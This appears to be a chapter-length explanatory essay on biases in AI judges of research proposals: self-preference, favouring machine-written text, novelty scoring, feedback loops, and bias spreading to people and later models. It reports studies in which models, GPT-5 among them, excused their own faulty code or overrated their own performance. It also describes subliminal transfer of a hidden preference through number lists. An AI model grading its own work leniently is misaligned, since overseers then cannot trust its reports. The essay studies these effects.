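After some unrelated trivia, the models read about "Person X", who had heard that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and said the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on all four and Claude's was 1. People who did the same tasks in a 2019 experiment also disapproved, but less strongly, with medians of 3 to 4.

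Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, since Person X relied on a base rate just as the models had. However, the models' judgement of Person X's accuracy is defensible if they assumed that nurses never perform surgery. Suppose a man has a 70 per cent chance of being the doctor and a woman 30 per cent, and half of doctors but only 5 per cent of nurses perform surgery. If each has performed surgery, Bayes' rule gives the man a 96 per cent chance of being a doctor and the woman 81 per cent, so Person X is right. But if no nurse performs surgery, both are certainly doctors, and Person X is wrong. In a separate experiment, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero in at least 99 per cent of trials.

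That defence is weaker for other jobs. The models also condemned Person X for saying that a man who had carved a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who had done so, or that a man who had poured concrete was more likely to be a construction worker. Many people carve meat or pour concrete without doing it for a living, so the base rate should still affect the judgement. People judged Person X less harshly over these jobs than over doctors, while the models condemned Person X strongly in every case.

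In another test, Claude had up to 30 cents to share with Person X. It typically gave Person X nothing, but gave 15 cents to someone who said the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave each of them about 15 cents. A judge like Claude 3.7 Sonnet might therefore mark down a health proposal that directs screening to men because they have the disease more often, even if it would use the same base rate to estimate a patient's risk.

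## Do models favour familiar ideas and machine-written text?

Even if the foundation removes every name, university and country from its proposals, the writing can still affect how the model scores them. The model learned from past text, so it may give higher scores to text that it assigns a high probability. If so, it will underrate unusual ideas, which few people have written about, and overrate prose that resembles its own.

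### Measuring familiarity

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a particular model. Suppose one proposal says the water filter contains "fine clean sand", and the model gives these three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. Another proposal says "fine clean ash", and the model gives "ash" a probability of only 1/64. The product is now 1/512 and the perplexity is 8. For a text of n words,

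perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. This is the exponential of the average loss, so training lowers perplexity on the training text. Nothing in the formula depends on whether sand or ash cleans water better.

A judge might give familiar text a higher score for at least two reasons. Clumsy writing and careless mistakes tend to be improbable, so a model could learn to treat improbability as a sign of low quality. Post-training could also teach an assistant both to write the kind of answer its reward model prefers and to rate such answers highly. Low perplexity and high scores would then occur together without one causing the other.

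In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found that nearly all of the judges they tested tended to favour the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the one more predictable to the judge, whether or not either answer was the judge's own. A model usually assigns higher probability to its own output than to other text, so a preference for familiar text can look like a preference for its own output.

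Perplexity leaves much of a judge's preference unexplained. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined how a judge chose between answers in different languages. Its preference correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for roughly 9 to 16 per cent of the variation. Even at the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more inclined to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese.

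### Products, papers and films

The best-known test of whether models favour machine-written text comes from Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open models write their own versions. The models wrote the product descriptions from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human advertisement, and the paper abstracts from the full text.

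The same five models then chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review and which film to buy. They saw each pair of descriptions in both orders. Because the machine-written text might have been better, 13 research assistants faced the same choices for the text by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without knowing which descriptions were machine-written.

| Item | Writer | People chose the machine's text | Models chose the machine's text |
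|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The difference was very large for products, smaller for papers, and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The human figures are rough, because only six human assistants judged each kind of item and they weren't spending their own money. The comparison also assumes that people are the right standard. That seems reasonable for an advertisement, which is meant to appeal to people. It seems less reasonable for an abstract, where a clearer summary might be the better choice even if the assistants didn't notice the clarity.

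### Does a model prefer its own writing?

Own-model preference is a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model more than the text's quality and any general preference for machine-written text would explain. If GPT-4 favours only GPT-4's writing, the foundation could avoid the problem by using another company's model as the judge, but switching won't help if all models favour the same kind of text.

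A model can choose its own text more often than another model's without favouring it for being its own. In a hypothetical test, two models, A and B, each choose between human and machine-written descriptions. A prefers its own text to the human's 90 per cent of the time, and prefers B's text to the human's 70 per cent of the time. B chooses A's text 80 per cent of the time and its own 60 per cent. On average, the models choose their own text 75 per cent of the time and each other's text equally often, so there is no overall own-model preference. Both models find A's text more attractive than B's, and A is more inclined than B to choose machine-written text of any kind.

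In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) applied this test to Laurito and colleagues' public data, which contained 21,828 valid choices. Models chose their own text 1.3 percentage points more often than other models' text for products, 1.0 point less often for papers and 5.4 points more often for films. The combined estimate was 1.9 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To test how easily chance could produce a gap of this size, Żatuchin shuffled which text counted as each model's own. Of the 120 possible arrangements, 17 gave a gap at least as large.

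The models' shared preference for machine-written text was much stronger than any preference for their own. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95 per cent of the time. The model that wrote the text was also the one that chose it most often in only four of the 15 machine-written sets, and chance alone would give about three.

A model's tendency to choose by position can create or hide a preference for its own text. Llama seemed biased against its own product descriptions by nearly 20 points, but in most of those pairs its choice depended on the order of the descriptions. When Żatuchin counted only the pairs in which Llama chose the same description in both orders, the gap almost disappeared.

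The re-analysis would have had a 97 per cent chance of detecting a five-point own-model preference, but it could easily have missed a preference of two or three points. It covers five models that are now old. Żatuchin discloses running a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the answer. However, anyone can repeat the calculation.

Some studies find that models favour their own outputs, even when a program can check the answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models check whether outputs obeyed instructions such as "no commas" and whether code passed its tests. Some models were more than 50 per cent more likely to wrongly pass a failed output if it was their own. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own faulty code as an unrelated model's.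 However, 97 per cent of its verdicts on code were correct, so these errors were a small share of the total.

On a set of medical conversations, GPT-5 overestimated its own performance by about 4 points compared with a panel of models. But Llama 4 Maverick was less likely to excuse its own failures than those of unrelated models.

A judge can also favour its own wrong answer because the question is hard. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge chose the substitute almost as often as its own answer, it was mostly failing to spot bad answers. When comparing answers for helpfulness, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answer a 39.1 per cent chance of winning on average, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave another model's. For Gemma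 2 9B, the figures were 43.5 per cent and 22.9 points, so much of its preference for its own answers remained. About half of the earlier results the team re-examined were no longer statistically significant.

Even the remaining own-model preference may not reflect a liking for the model's own writing. Suppose a model wrongly calculates that 17 × 6 is 112. As a judge, it makes the same mistake, so it accepts its own answer and rejects another model's wrong answer of 96. This comparison would count that as own-model preference, although the judge would have accepted 112 from any source. Żatuchin makes a similar point about a 2024 experiment in which models chose between a passage from a search and one that a model had written. The models clearly preferred their own passages, but a passage that a model wrote also repeats the answer it would have given anyway.

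Style explains another part of models' preference for their own answers. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), Chen and colleagues compared judges' scores with outside judges' scores, to avoid penalising a model for correctly recognising that its answer was better. According to Żatuchin's literature review, rewriting both answers in one style reduced own-model preference by a third to a half. The review also describes a test of 20 judges on pairs of answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. Some models therefore seem to prefer their own answers on some tasks, but this isn't a general rule.

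Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, using lists of story ingredients instead of prose. Each of ten models picked 20 ingredients from a list of 200, and all ten then scored the selections without knowing which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. The team adjusted for this and for each judge's severity, and excluded two judges that gave most selections one of two adjacent scores. The remaining eight judges favoured their own selections by an average of 0.003 points.

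The preference returned when a judge was told that a selection was "your own". Selections with that label scored about 0.4 points higher than those labelled as another language model's, whether or not the label was true. A model may therefore judge unlabelled work fairly but still be influenced by being told that the work is its own, much as other models are influenced by the name of a famous university.

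### A blind trial of research proposals

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues tested newer judges on a task close to the foundation's. For each of eight real research projects, an expert supplied a title, background and goal. A researcher working on the topic wrote a one-page plan from these, and so did ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. The team removed all names and used ChatGPT to correct the grammar of the human plans, so that typing errors would not identify them. Four physicists and several AI reviewers scored the 32 plans from 1 to 5 on four criteria.

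| Reviewer | Human-written plans | AI-written plans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people | 3.52 | 3.51 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 | +0.88 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 | +0.94 |
| Codex 5.5 Pro | 3.50 | 4.51 | +1.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.72 | 4.24 | +0.52 |

People and models gave the human plans similar scores, so almost all of their disagreement was about the AI-written ones. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 both gave ChatGPT's plans their highest average score, and Claude Opus gave Claude's plans the lowest average of the three AI writers. As in Żatuchin's re-analysis, the models seem to share a taste rather than favour plans from their own model.

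The three strongest AI reviewers also correctly identified whether a human or a machine had written each of the 32 plans, so they could have been rewarding machine authorship itself. Liu and colleagues had Codex score the plans before asking it who had written them. This made no difference, but Codex might have recognised the style while scoring. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised only 67 per cent of the AI-written plans, and its preference for them was about half as large. This is consistent with recognition affecting the preference, but a result from one weaker model isn't enough to establish it.

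The scoring guide may explain some of the gap, because it awarded top marks for a logical sequence of coherent phases and a precise list of tools. The AI-written plans usually had five neat phases and exhaustive lists, and the AI reviewers scored them 1.1 to 1.2 points higher for clarity and structure. They scored them only 0.6 to 0.8 points higher on whether the methods suited the scientific goal, which is harder to satisfy with a template. A reviewer who applied the guide literally might favour the AI-written plans without recognising or caring who wrote them. The human reviewers called some plans "too clean" and objected to their unrealistic timelines.

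The study covered only eight projects, so a few weak human plans could have shifted the averages a lot. The four human reviewers also co-authored the study and often disagreed. But the AI reviewers preferred the AI-written plans in all eight projects, while the human reviewers preferred the human plan in five.

Evidence from actual peer review is less clear. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews. Reviews with signs of AI use appeared to favour papers with signs of AI use, but differences in the papers' quality explained this. Some of these reviews may be by people who reached their own verdict and had a model polish the wording, so the finding doesn't contradict the blind trial, in which models chose the scores themselves.

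### Do models mark down unusual ideas?

Liu and colleagues' trial compared different plans for the same ideas, so it can't show how models treat original ideas. Machado (2026) studied this in *Generative AI bias against scientific novelty*, using 139 proposals submitted to the Austrian Science Fund. GPT-4o compared pairs of proposals and chose which to fund. Human reviewers' novelty ratings helped predict which proposals people funded but not which GPT-4o chose, according to a summary in Kousha and Thelwall's *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026).

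This shows a failure to reward novelty, not a penalty for it. The comparison also favours the human reviewers, because those who called a proposal novel probably influenced whether it was funded. Human reviewers can penalise new ideas too. In an older study of 150 proposals, reported by Times Higher Education, high novelty lowered a proposal's ranking by roughly 30 places. A model trained on such reviews could learn the same penalty.

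*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite bias. Its system rewrites the wrong answer in a pair to give it some trait, then checks whether a judge makes more mistakes. One bias that passed this check was "novelty bias", a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. But the system accepts any increase in errors, however small, and the judges were open models with at most 14 billion weights. They were also judging answers to questions about general knowledge, logic, mathematics and code, and an odd fact in a wrong answer is not much like an original research idea.

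Some of this conflict may come from model judges avoiding extreme scores. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) gave models research ideas along with related work and a scoring guide. The models rarely rated an idea "not novel", but also avoided the highest rating. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that models' verdicts on machine-learning ideas tend towards medium novelty, although their reasoning often resembles that of human reviewers.

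Suppose experts rate a routine idea 1 out of 5 for novelty and an original one 5, while a model rates them 2.5 and 3.5. The model ranks the ideas correctly but overrates the routine one and underrates the original one. If the experts and the model both score the original idea two points lower for feasibility, it wins by two points on the experts' totals but loses by one on the model's.

AI judges also differ in how readily they call work new. *PRISM* (2026) compared AI reviewing systems and found that SEA described the work as novel in 83 per cent of its claims about novelty, while DeepReview did so in 41 per cent and human reviewers in 62 per cent. Machine-written ideas may get a particular advantage. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that AI judges consistently rated model-written research questions as highly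 novel, but human experts disagreed. Many of the questions were narrow or stayed close to the source material, and the judges often missed these problems unless asked about them specifically.

A model that can't recognise novelty might rely on the author's claim to it. Kousha and Thelwall examined the scores ChatGPT gave almost 99,000 articles from Britain's 2021 national research assessment, based on titles and abstracts alone. About 17.5 per cent of the abstracts contained a phrase such as "a novel approach". Articles with these phrases scored 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on average, depending on the broad field, on a scale from 1 to 4. In health and life sciences, the difference was 0.116 points for originality but only 0.002 for rigour.

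Researchers with original findings have more reason to use such phrases, so this does not show that the phrases raised the scores. Kousha and Thelwall also describe stronger evidence from an experiment in which models rewrote 120 conference papers to sound more assertive or more cautious about their novelty. The assertive versions generally scored higher than the originals and the cautious ones lower, though the effect varied between the five AI reviewers. A model can therefore undervalue a new idea and still give a paper too much credit for claiming to be novel.

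Models' topic preferences are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had two open models score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life sciences journals. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B tended to give higher scores to work on viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to work involving surveys, patients and students. The virus papers might have been better. But Google's Gemma 3 27B gave relatively higher scores to machine-learning research than GPT-OSS-120B did. If two models consistently disagree about which topics deserve more credit, at least one must be biased, even if nobody knows which.

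The word most strongly associated with high scores from GPT-OSS-120B was "we", which appeared in 55.5 per cent of the higher-scoring abstracts and 39.1 per cent of the others. Some journals require a more impersonal style, so this may partly reflect differences between journals.

### Poor judgement or biased judgement?

A model can also judge research badly without favouring any kind of text or idea. Suppose every proposal deserves 70. One judge gives each proposal 60 or 80 at random, while another gives 80 to every machine-written proposal and 60 to every human-written one. Both are always wrong by 10 points. If the foundation has each judge score every proposal many times, the first judge's average for each proposal will approach 70, but the second's won't change. Many real errors fall between these cases. For example, a model might misread one proposal in the same way every time. Averaging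 can't correct that error, even if the model doesn't treat any group of proposals worse than another.

Current models have trouble telling good research proposals from bad ones. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in 92 pairs about AI safety. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, newer models scored near chance, and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. Tossing a coin for 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40 and 60 per cent, so small differences between models mean little. A score well below 50 per cent would suggest a bias, because a model that consistently chooses the worse proposals must prefer something about them. A score near 50 per cent could come from guessing, or from a bias that helps the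 better proposal as often as it hurts it.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any of them. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. They may have failed to recognise why the human work was better, preferred any machine-written text, or preferred only their own. Asking each model to choose the better of two pieces of human work would test the first explanation, and asking it to compare the human work with another model's output would help distinguish between the other two.

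## What happens when biased judgements reach people and later models?

Suppose the foundation's model marks down proposals from Malawi, and the foundation funds only the top scorers. Two years later, it checks which water filters worked and trains a new model on the results. The foundation's records contain plenty of working filters from Stanford and almost none from Malawi, because nobody paid for the Malawian ones. The new model therefore can't learn from this data that the old one scored Malawian proposals too low.

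This is a feedback loop in which a system's decisions determine which outcomes people record, and those records become the next training data. The college from the earlier examples has the same problem, because it sees exam results only for the students it admitted.

### How two equal districts drift apart

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for the north of a city and black for the south. Every day the police draw a ball, send their one patrol to the district of that colour and put the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The police record no crime in the other district that day.

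Suppose crime is equally common in both districts and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The urn doesn't change on days when the patrol finds nothing, so we can skip those days. The table shows what happens if the first three recorded crimes are all in the north.

| Crimes recorded | Balls in the urn | Chance that the next patrol goes north |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 north, 1 south | 50% |
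| 1 | 2 north, 1 south | 67% |
| 2 | 3 north, 1 south | 75% |
| 3 | 4 north, 1 south | 80% |

A run like this is common. Whichever district has the first crime, the probability that the next two happen there too is 2/3 × 3/4, or one half. Half of such cities will therefore soon send four out of five patrols to one district, even though the districts are identical.

The split has no tendency to return to the middle. With four red balls and one black, the next record raises the north's share to 5/6 with a probability of 0.8 or lowers it to 4/6 with a probability of 0.2, so the average is still 80 per cent. As the urn fills, each new ball changes the share less, and the share settles. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution, whose shape depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour,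 every split is equally likely. If it starts with ten of each, about two-thirds of cities end up with between 39 and 61 per cent of their patrols in the north. If years of heavier policing have left 15 red balls and 5 black ones, the final share averages 75 per cent, so the old bias persists on average, and chance adds a further bias in each city.

If crime rates differ even slightly, the long-run result is more extreme. When patrols find crime on 10 per cent of visits to one district and 11 per cent of visits to the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second. With a difference this small, however, a typical city starting from one ball of each colour would need to record billions of crimes before the second district got nine-tenths of the patrols. Bigger differences take effect sooner. The team simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug crime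 which implied that the district with more crime should get 56.7 per cent of the patrols. Its share rose to 100 per cent over 1,000 simulated days, with old records gradually dropping out of the urn as they do in real software.

Residents can report crimes in districts with no patrol, so their reports weaken the feedback loop, but the team found that the reports don't remove it.

The proposed correction discards some of the crimes that patrols discover. Suppose the police spend 80 days in the north and 20 in the south, and find a crime on one day in ten in both districts. They record eight crimes in the north and two in the south. The correction keeps each record with a probability equal to the other district's share of the patrols, so on average it keeps 20 per cent of the eight and 80 per cent of the two. That leaves 1.6 records from each district, matching their equal crime rates.

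A police force could do this without seeing inside the software, because it changes only the input. When the team tried it in simulations of PredPol, a commercial program, the predictions fluctuated around the right ratio. But the method relies on patrols finding crime in proportion to how much there is. If officers stop more people per visit in the north, the north will still look more criminal after the correction. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail in that case.

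### A bias that was in no dataset

In the urn model, a bias can develop between identical districts by chance. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models develop biases between groups of people in a similar way.

The researchers, from Princeton and the University of Chicago, had 16 models play a hiring consultant in a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, applied for a job. The model chose one and was then told whether the hire had succeeded. There were four types of job, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Every applicant had a 90 per cent chance of success in every job, but the model wasn't told that.

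The team measured how strongly each player sorted the groups into different job types. Their index is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly over the four types and 2 if each group gets only one type. Random hiring scores above 0 because 40 hires never come out perfectly even.

| Who did the hiring | Sorting index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before it answered | 0.89 |
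| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The newest and largest models from each developer averaged 1.39. Within each model family, newer and larger versions sorted more than their predecessors, even though they tend to do better on a standard social bias test that uses single questions.

The models sort because they do too little to learn about the alternatives. Suppose a model hires a Tufa doctor, who succeeds, and then keeps hiring Tufas for similar jobs until one fails. If there are ten such jobs and each hire has a 90 per cent chance of success, it will give all ten to Tufas 39 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of nine). The model loses nothing, since any other applicant would have had the same chance of success, but it never learns that a Weki would have done just as well. When the team cut the success rate to 10 per cent, early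 choices usually failed, so the models tried more groups, and most sorted less.

The models were also bad at finding real differences. In another version, each group was best at one type of job, with success rates from 75 to 90 per cent. After 40 rounds, the two models tested named the best group for a job 26.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. Doubling the number of rounds didn't help.

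To check that the models had no prior opinion of the invented names, the team collected 400 single first choices from each and found sorting scores between 0.03 and 0.23. They compared these with 0.25, the score for random choice over 40 hires. Over 400, random choice would score only about 0.02, so some models' first choices were not quite random. Repeating the game is a better test. For most models, the favoured group for each job changed between runs about as much as it did among people. Claude Sonnet 4 was more consistent when it answered directly, so some of its very high score may reflect a tendency it had before the game.

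When the team used real groups (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants) and jobs associated with stereotypes about them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted applicants by group as strongly as they had with the invented groups, but in much the same way every time. That looks like inherited bias. The usual bias against the Weki can't be inherited, because no training text said anything about them. A model may have inherited its habit of repeating whatever worked first, but which group benefits depends on luck during the game. Neither an audit of the training data nor a paired test run before the model started hiring could find such a bias.

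Employers usually know more about an applicant than which group they belong to. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and tattoo shape. With age and education added, most models came close to choosing at random, but Gemini and Claude stayed at an index of around 0.7.

Telling the models to be fair worked only sometimes, but rewarding them for variety worked much better. The team offered a bonus of one point for the first hire from a group in a type of job, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. Almost every model then sorted groups into job types less than random choice would, though Gemini remained biased. If groups really do differ in the skills a job needs, however, the bonus rewards some worse hires.

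*Hiring as Exploration* (2024) describes a method that instead adds a bonus for uncertainty to a candidate's predicted quality. The bonus is larger when the employer has less evidence about similar people. If the foundation used this method and predicted 75 for a Stanford proposal and 70 for a Malawian one, bonuses of 2 and 10 would bring the totals to 77 and 80, and it would fund the Malawian proposal. As it saw more Malawian projects, its predictions for them would improve and the bonus would shrink. The paper reports that the method can bring in more people from under-represented groups without an explicit diversity goal, but that trying less familiar candidates may mean hiring some weaker workers.

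### Do people take over a model's bias?

A biased judgement can also bias the people who read it. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants.

In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image classifier trained on these answers said "sad" 65 per cent of the time, so a single model amplified the bias in its training data. New participants then judged each set, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. They had answered "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time before working with the classifier, and averaged 56.3 per cent while working with it, a large effect (d = 0.84).

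That figure includes only the answers people gave before seeing the classifier's answer to the same set, so they had learned to see more sadness and weren't simply copying. Three other groups of 50 saw answers from people or were misinformed about where the answers came from.

| Answers came from | Participants were told | "Sad" in first block | "Sad" in last block | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
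|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | An AI | 50.7% | 61.4% | 33% |
| Classifier | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% | 17% |
| People | An AI | 49.0% | 54.6% | 32% |
| People | A person | No significant change | No significant change | 11% |

Both the label and the classifier's more lopsided answers affected the bias people learned. The label had the greater influence on whether people gave way in a disagreement.

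In a second task, people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points on average raised people's estimates by only about 2 points (d = 0.28), although the shift was about 5 points in a longer follow-up. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate. The two effects were the same size, but people believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

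The last experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which drew white men in 85 per cent of its pictures of financial managers. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at the generated pictures and then chose again. The share who picked the white man rose from 32.4 to 38.2 per cent. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the share fell from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent.

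Glickman and Sharot describe a feedback loop, but their main experiment covers only one cycle. They did not train another classifier on the newly biased answers to see whether the bias kept growing.

Other experiments have found similar effects with different tasks. In a University of Washington study, 528 people chose job candidates with help from simulated AI systems. They showed little bias on their own but mirrored the racial bias in the recommendations. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), 782 people saw photographs of strangers and picked character traits for them. Their choices became more stereotyped when the advice they received matched gender stereotypes. Advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed their original bias, though they followed it less readily. People in both studies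 could see the recommendations while choosing, so the results could reflect compliance rather than a lasting change of mind.

### Does the bias last?

The Stable Diffusion experiment shows that an effect can last a few minutes after people stop seeing the pictures. Two studies with simulated medical tasks tested more directly what happens when the AI stops helping. In three experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people who had worked with a biased system kept making its errors without its help.

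Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, tested the same idea with 86 medical students. The students diagnosed an invented disease by judging which of two colours was more common in a tissue sample. Half got advice from a simulated AI that was right about 50 samples and wrong about ten, all with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light ones. Everyone then judged 25 new samples alone. Those who had received advice made more errors than the others on the type of sample the AI had got wrong, even though they had known the correct rule from the start.

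The students judged the unaided samples immediately afterwards, and nobody told them whether their answers were right. A real trainee would sometimes find out that a diagnosis was wrong, which might correct the habit. The advice may also have had benefits. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same students were slightly more accurate afterwards on cases where the AI had been right. It also describes an experiment in which conversations with an AI reduced people's misconceptions about psychology more than neutral conversations did, and the difference remained two months later. An AI's influence can therefore last for months, but in that experiment the AI gave correct information with explanations. Glickman and Sharot say that more research is needed on how long a learned bias lasts.

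The best attempt to find such an effect outside the laboratory found no clear effect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) studied Metaculus, a website where people forecast events such as elections. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made very similar errors on 568 past questions (average correlation 0.77), so asking all three would add little variety. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Spiro compared the site's forecasts before the launch with those from February 2023 onwards. The forecasts had moved towards the models' predictions, but also towards what happened. After allowing for the movement towards what happened, the remaining movement towards the models' predictions was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.36).

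This doesn't refute the laboratory results. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled. The timing is a bigger problem. Spiro took the first forecast after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old, but measured the pull towards models released later. Forecasters couldn't have consulted those models, so the test works only if the original ChatGPT made similar errors.

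Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT, people's errors across five subject areas closely resembled the models' errors. Five data points are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that the models learned those errors from people. If so, a later resemblance wouldn't by itself show that the models had influenced anyone.

### How a leaning passes from one model to another

A student model trained on a teacher model's answers also learns the teacher's biases, and the way developers select those answers can make the biases stronger. Suppose the teacher describes a harbour levy as "ruinous" 80 per cent of the time and "fair" the rest. If developers keep only its most probable answer, perhaps to get a cleaner dataset, every answer about the levy in the student's training data will describe it as "ruinous".

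Writing by people can dilute the leaning. If half of the next model's text about the levy comes from the 80 per cent teacher and half from people who are evenly split, the new model learns 65 per cent. If that model then supplies half of the text for its successor, the figure falls to 57.5 per cent. But if people have picked up "ruinous" from the models, their writing will reinforce the leaning. Using an LLM judge to select the training text could also reduce the dilution, since such judges often rate machine-written prose more highly.

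A 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggests that deleting everything the teacher wrote about the levy may not be enough to stop the leaning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains, they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a student on the numbers alone and asked for its favourite animal. It sometimes chose cats, with replies like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model. Other researchers found it in a small Gemma model.

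Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally needed a teacher and student built from the same base model. A likely reason is that the teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which numbers it generates, and a student with the same starting weights can most easily imitate those choices by moving towards the same internal state. In a model with different weights, the same numbers would have no particular connection with cats. The training method may also matter. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a technique that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights instead of the original ones. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation for the GPT models.

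The risk therefore seems greatest when a company makes several assistants from one base model and uses one to write training data for another. A preference for cats is also much simpler than a habit of underrating proposals from Malawi, and the experiment doesn't show that such a habit would pass through lists of numbers. Ordinary generated essays and ratings can contain a visible bias, whichever base models the developers use.

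### Are research proposals becoming more alike?

If many applicants use the same few models, their proposals could become more alike. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), a study from Northwestern University, looked for signs of this in American research funding. It combined confidential proposals, including rejected ones, from two large universities with all publicly released awards from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other sciences.

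Proposals with more signs of AI use were less distinctive. At NIH, they were more likely to win funding, and the funded projects produced more papers early on, but most of the extra papers were not among the most highly cited. At NSF, AI use had no comparable link with winning funding or with output.

These are correlations, and several things could produce them. Researchers with conventional ideas may be more willing to let a model write for them. A method that detects AI use from wording may misclassify generic human prose as AI-written, which would exaggerate the link between AI use and sameness. At NIH, well-organised teams might adopt new tools sooner and win more grants. The different results at the two agencies make it hard to argue that AI-assisted writing helps with reviewers in general.

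The study also compares texts, which can become more alike while their ideas stay different. Two engineers with unrelated designs for a water filter might ask the same model to polish their summaries and end up using many of the same words. Even if the ideas have become more conventional, science as a whole may not have narrowed. Malaria proposals could come to resemble each other while funders support research on as many diseases as before.

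A randomised experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could randomly assign applicants to work with or without a model, then have specialists summarise every proposal in the same plain style and judge how much the ideas differ. If the AI-assisted ideas were still more alike, polished wording couldn't explain the similarity.

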